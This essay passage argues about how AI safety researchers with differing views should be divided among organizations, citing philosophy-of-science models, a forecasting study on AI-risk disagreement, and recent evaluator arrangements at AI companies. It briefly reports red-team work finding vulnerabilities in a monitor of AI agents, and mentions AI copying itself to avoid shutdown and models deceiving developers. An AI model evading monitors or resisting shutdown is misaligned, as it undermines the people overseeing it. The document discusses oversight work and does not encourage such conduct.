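where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings, and k measures how quickly extra people help (0.22 here). The second term doesn't depend on N. The better approach therefore deserves a fixed number of extra people, about one and a half more than an even split in this example, whether the field has ten researchers or a thousand.

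If B could succeed only in cases where A succeeded too, moving two people to B would lower the chance of success to 50%. The benefit of splitting people between approaches therefore depends on whether the approaches fail for different reasons. A funder who backs two teams with very different p(doom)s gets none of this benefit if both teams run the same experiments.

### Finding people for the less promising approach

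If all ten researchers think A is better and act on it, nobody works on B. A separate organization whose members believe in B keeps people working on it, even if they overrate B. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their persistence, even if they were being unreasonable.

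Believers aren't strictly necessary, because a person can work on an approach without expecting it to succeed. Ambition can also send people to B. Suppose everyone wants a prize for solving the problem, and the researchers on a successful approach have equal chances of winning it. With all ten on A, each has a 5.4% chance. Someone who moves to B alone has a 6% chance, so one person moves. A second person's chance would fall from 5.8% to 5.4%, so no one else moves. With nine people on A and one on B, the chance of success is 54.8%, which is most of the available gain.

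The philosopher Michael Strevens made a related argument in 2003 about the priority rule, the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, and Strevens argued that the rule steers scientists towards roughly the division of labour society should want. Credit of this kind probably works less well in AI safety. Equity in a frontier company rewards the success of its products, so it gives nobody a reason to try a neglected approach elsewhere.

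Some approaches need several people before they produce anything. Kitcher considers an S-shaped formula for these. If B needs ten people to reach its maximum 30% chance of success, five people working together have a 15% chance, but one person working alone has less than 1%. Five believers in B at five different companies would have about a 4% chance between them. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move everybody at once. For approaches like this, hiring one dissenter per team would take people away from the main approach without giving the alternative much chance of success.

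These models assume that people know roughly how likely each approach is to succeed, which safety researchers don't. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticized both Kitcher's and Strevens's models. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg describes an alternative in which each point in a landscape is a research approach, and scientists learn which points are valuable only by exploring. A funder is in much the same position, and should treat 8–2 as an illustration of why B needs some people, not as advice on how many.

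### How much the groups should tell each other

Keeping organizations distinct might also mean limiting what they tell each other. The philosopher Kevin Zollman tested this idea in computer simulations published in 2007 and 2010. His simulated scientists repeatedly choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one with an unknown rate. Each uses whichever method currently looks better, then learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with.

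Suppose the new method is better, but its early results happen to be poor. If everyone sees every result, they may all give up on it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If results spread slowly, some scientists haven't heard about the failures and keep using the method. Less communication can therefore make the community more reliable, though also slower to reach a conclusion.

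*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings. The benefit of limiting communication appeared only in a narrow part of that range, where the problem was hard because there were few scientists, each experiment produced little data, or the new method was only slightly better. Elsewhere, more communication was at least as good. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing contact between scientists is "a robustly poor recommendation".

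AI safety looks like a hard problem in this sense, with few groups and ambiguous results, so it might fall within the narrow range, but nobody can measure the relevant quantities well enough to say. Zollman's 2010 paper gives a better reason to share results. He found that strong initial beliefs preserve variety just as limited communication does, and that combining the two can preserve disagreement indefinitely, so that the community never settles on the truth. Safety researchers already have strong beliefs, so a funder who wants MIRI and Anthropic to stay different doesn't need to keep them from reading each other's work.

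### Variety between institutions

The legal scholar Heather Gerken defended separation on different grounds in her 2005 article "Second-Order Diversity". Walker (2020), in *[Dis]integration*, explains that people usually judge diversity by whether each institution contains a mixture. Gerken argued for also valuing variety between institutions, because it lets people who are a minority overall form a majority somewhere and use the power that comes with it. Her examples are electoral districts and juries where a minority group is the majority.

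The same reasoning applies to grants. Suppose sixteen people review safety proposals in four committees of four, and four of the sixteen are pessimists. If each committee has one pessimist, that person has a voice in its decisions, but the other three members can outvote them every time. If the four pessimists serve together, they control a quarter of the grants and can show what results their judgment produces.

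The analogy fails when an institution's decisions affect everybody. One jury's verdict doesn't bind the next jury, and a bad grant mostly wastes money. But when a company decides whether to train a dangerous model, a nonprofit full of pessimists has no say, even though it controls its own research agenda.

### What like-minded teams miss

One reason to mix views is to catch more mistakes. Suppose three people review a safety plan, and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they miss things independently, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. If they have the same blind spot, all three will miss it 30% of the time, and the second and third reviewers will add reassurance without catching anything the first missed. Like-minded groups may also become more confident as they talk, as in the Colorado experiment, though later studies found this less often.

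Separation also affects who is present when a company makes a decision. Frontier companies do employ people who think the risk is substantial, but almost nobody who shares MIRI's view of alignment would take a job at one. The people who decide whether to train or release a model therefore rarely have to respond to that view from a colleague. They may have read the arguments in a book, but a colleague could also ask why this week's test result doesn't worry them.

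A mixed team also has drawbacks. People who disagree about whether a project should exist will spend time debating that question instead of working on the project. A research director who wants a working product from approach B in a year may reasonably hire only people who think B is worth trying.

### Eight weeks of argument

The best evidence on what happens when people with opposite views of AI risk work together comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its participants were 11 people who were sceptical about the risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in the subject. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project,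 and by others in the effective altruism community.

The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

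| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about five points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The effect of the discussion was smaller than that, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

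Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average. The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or real attempts by AI to gain power.

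The groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% that AI would lead to a severely bad outcome within a thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

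The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, most of the sceptics weren't safety researchers, and they hadn't shared an office for years as colleagues might. Still, 80 hours of debate barely changed their views, so a director who hires across the range in the hope of reaching agreement will probably be disappointed. The result also weakens one argument against mixing, which is that the only believer in approach B on a mixed team will soon give up on it. Social influence could work more slowly, though. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds.

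The study measured changes in p(doom), so it doesn't show whether people with opposing views catch each other's mistakes. Two people can improve a plan by discussing it even if neither changes their estimate of the risk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can get some of the benefits of mixing views without hiring anyone, by letting outsiders work inside the company. Amodei and Altman pledged in September 2026 to admit "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. On October 15 Anthropic announced the arrival of six people from METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the evaluators have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged legal advice, and usually can't see the architecture of the models. METR can publish its findings without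 Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

This arrangement gives outsiders access to training records and internal incident reports, which may contain the most important evidence. Outsiders have mostly tested finished models. The arrangement also puts people who own no shares in the company alongside people who do.

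It could fail for several reasons, including having too few people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier company and will use most of their time keeping up with the documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The science is also weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

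Companies also choose their evaluators and can influence what those evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. Its first choice of evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

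OpenAI's version is narrower. On November 16 it signed agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessments are short. Six people from Apollo are staying for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

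Employees must also feel free to talk to outside evaluators, because frightened employees will tell them very little. Two of the three people OpenAI fired on October 1 told CNBC, for *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

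Embedding evaluators in a company brings in independence, but not necessarily a different view of the risk. The company could choose evaluators who already share its outlook, or evaluators could absorb that outlook over months of working alongside its staff. Asking each evaluator for a risk estimate before and after the posting would be an easy way to check.

### A worried researcher on the board

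Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, on September 9, 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and says he joined because OpenAI could reduce it significantly by responding well to the challenge.

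His appointment addresses the problem of authority, which embedding does not. He also joined the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which the foundation says governs safety practices across OpenAI. Altman left that committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), which removed one obvious conflict of interest.

But Christiano is one member, and colleagues who disagree can outvote him. On the board of the commercial company, he is an observer without a vote. He also depends on the company's staff for information, and directors usually can't publish what they learn. If he says nothing in public for a year, outsiders won't know whether OpenAI has improved or he has lost every argument. His presence may still reassure people, although he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism. He asked the world to judge AI developers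 by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and the effect of his appointment should be judged the same way.

Moving a worried expert to where one company makes decisions also meant that the government lost his help in testing every company's models. Christiano, a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that tests frontier models, will now recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

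### Secondments and attacks on a plan

Short staff exchanges are an easier way to mix views. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI trying to defeat the system that monitors its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. METR reported in October 2026 that the two had found new vulnerabilities. The two sides didn't have to agree about the risk of extinction for this to be useful, because the vulnerabilities existed regardless of anyone's estimate of that risk.

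Three weeks is enough time to break a system but not to learn how a company makes decisions. A visitor who hopes for a job offer may also be less critical of the host. Exchanges in the other direction would also help. A company engineer who spent a month at MIRI could look for ways to evade its draft treaty on halting AI development, and would probably know more of them than MIRI's staff.

Outsiders can also criticize the company's reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR judged that the argument didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR faulted the sample size, the wording of the questions and how finely they distinguished between answers. METR published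 both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on how the two differed.

Outside review is a good way to catch mistakes, and it leaves a record anyone can check. But METR's review came out in May, about a report from February, and it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. A review can't change a decision the company has already made. It also covers only the arguments the company chose to write down.

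Reviewers and developers could start earlier by looking for flaws in a plan together before training begins. Each side would list observations that would show the plan was failing, and they would keep the ones both accepted. The forecasting study suggests that this shared list would be short, since its two groups wanted such different evidence. METR's finding on whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown could be on it, because it mattered to both groups. But the exercise would achieve nothing if the company could ignore the list when one of those observations was made.

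### When separation helps and when it harms

Separation helps when the organizations take different approaches and can use each other's results. The second condition is demanding because a nonprofit that solves part of the alignment problem usually needs a company to apply the solution. In the original example, if the company working on A adopted only half of B's successes because it distrusted the people who produced them, the chance of success with eight on A and two on B would fall from 55% to 53%, which is worse than putting everyone on A. The company has to adopt at least two thirds of B's successes for separation to help. A funder who supports a dissenting organization should therefore also pay to make its results usable by people who disagree with it.

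Keeping views apart does harm when one side can make a decision alone that affects everyone. Suppose five companies could each release a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Differences between institutions make this worse, because the most optimistic company decides for all of them. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Adding a sixth organization of pessimists doesn't change the 41% unless it has some power over the other five.

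A funder can therefore keep research groups distinct and still require mixed views among the people who approve training runs and releases. If a company's research director can recruit only two people who disagree with the prevailing view there, those two will probably do more good on the committee that can delay a model than on a research team where everybody else wants to get on with the work.
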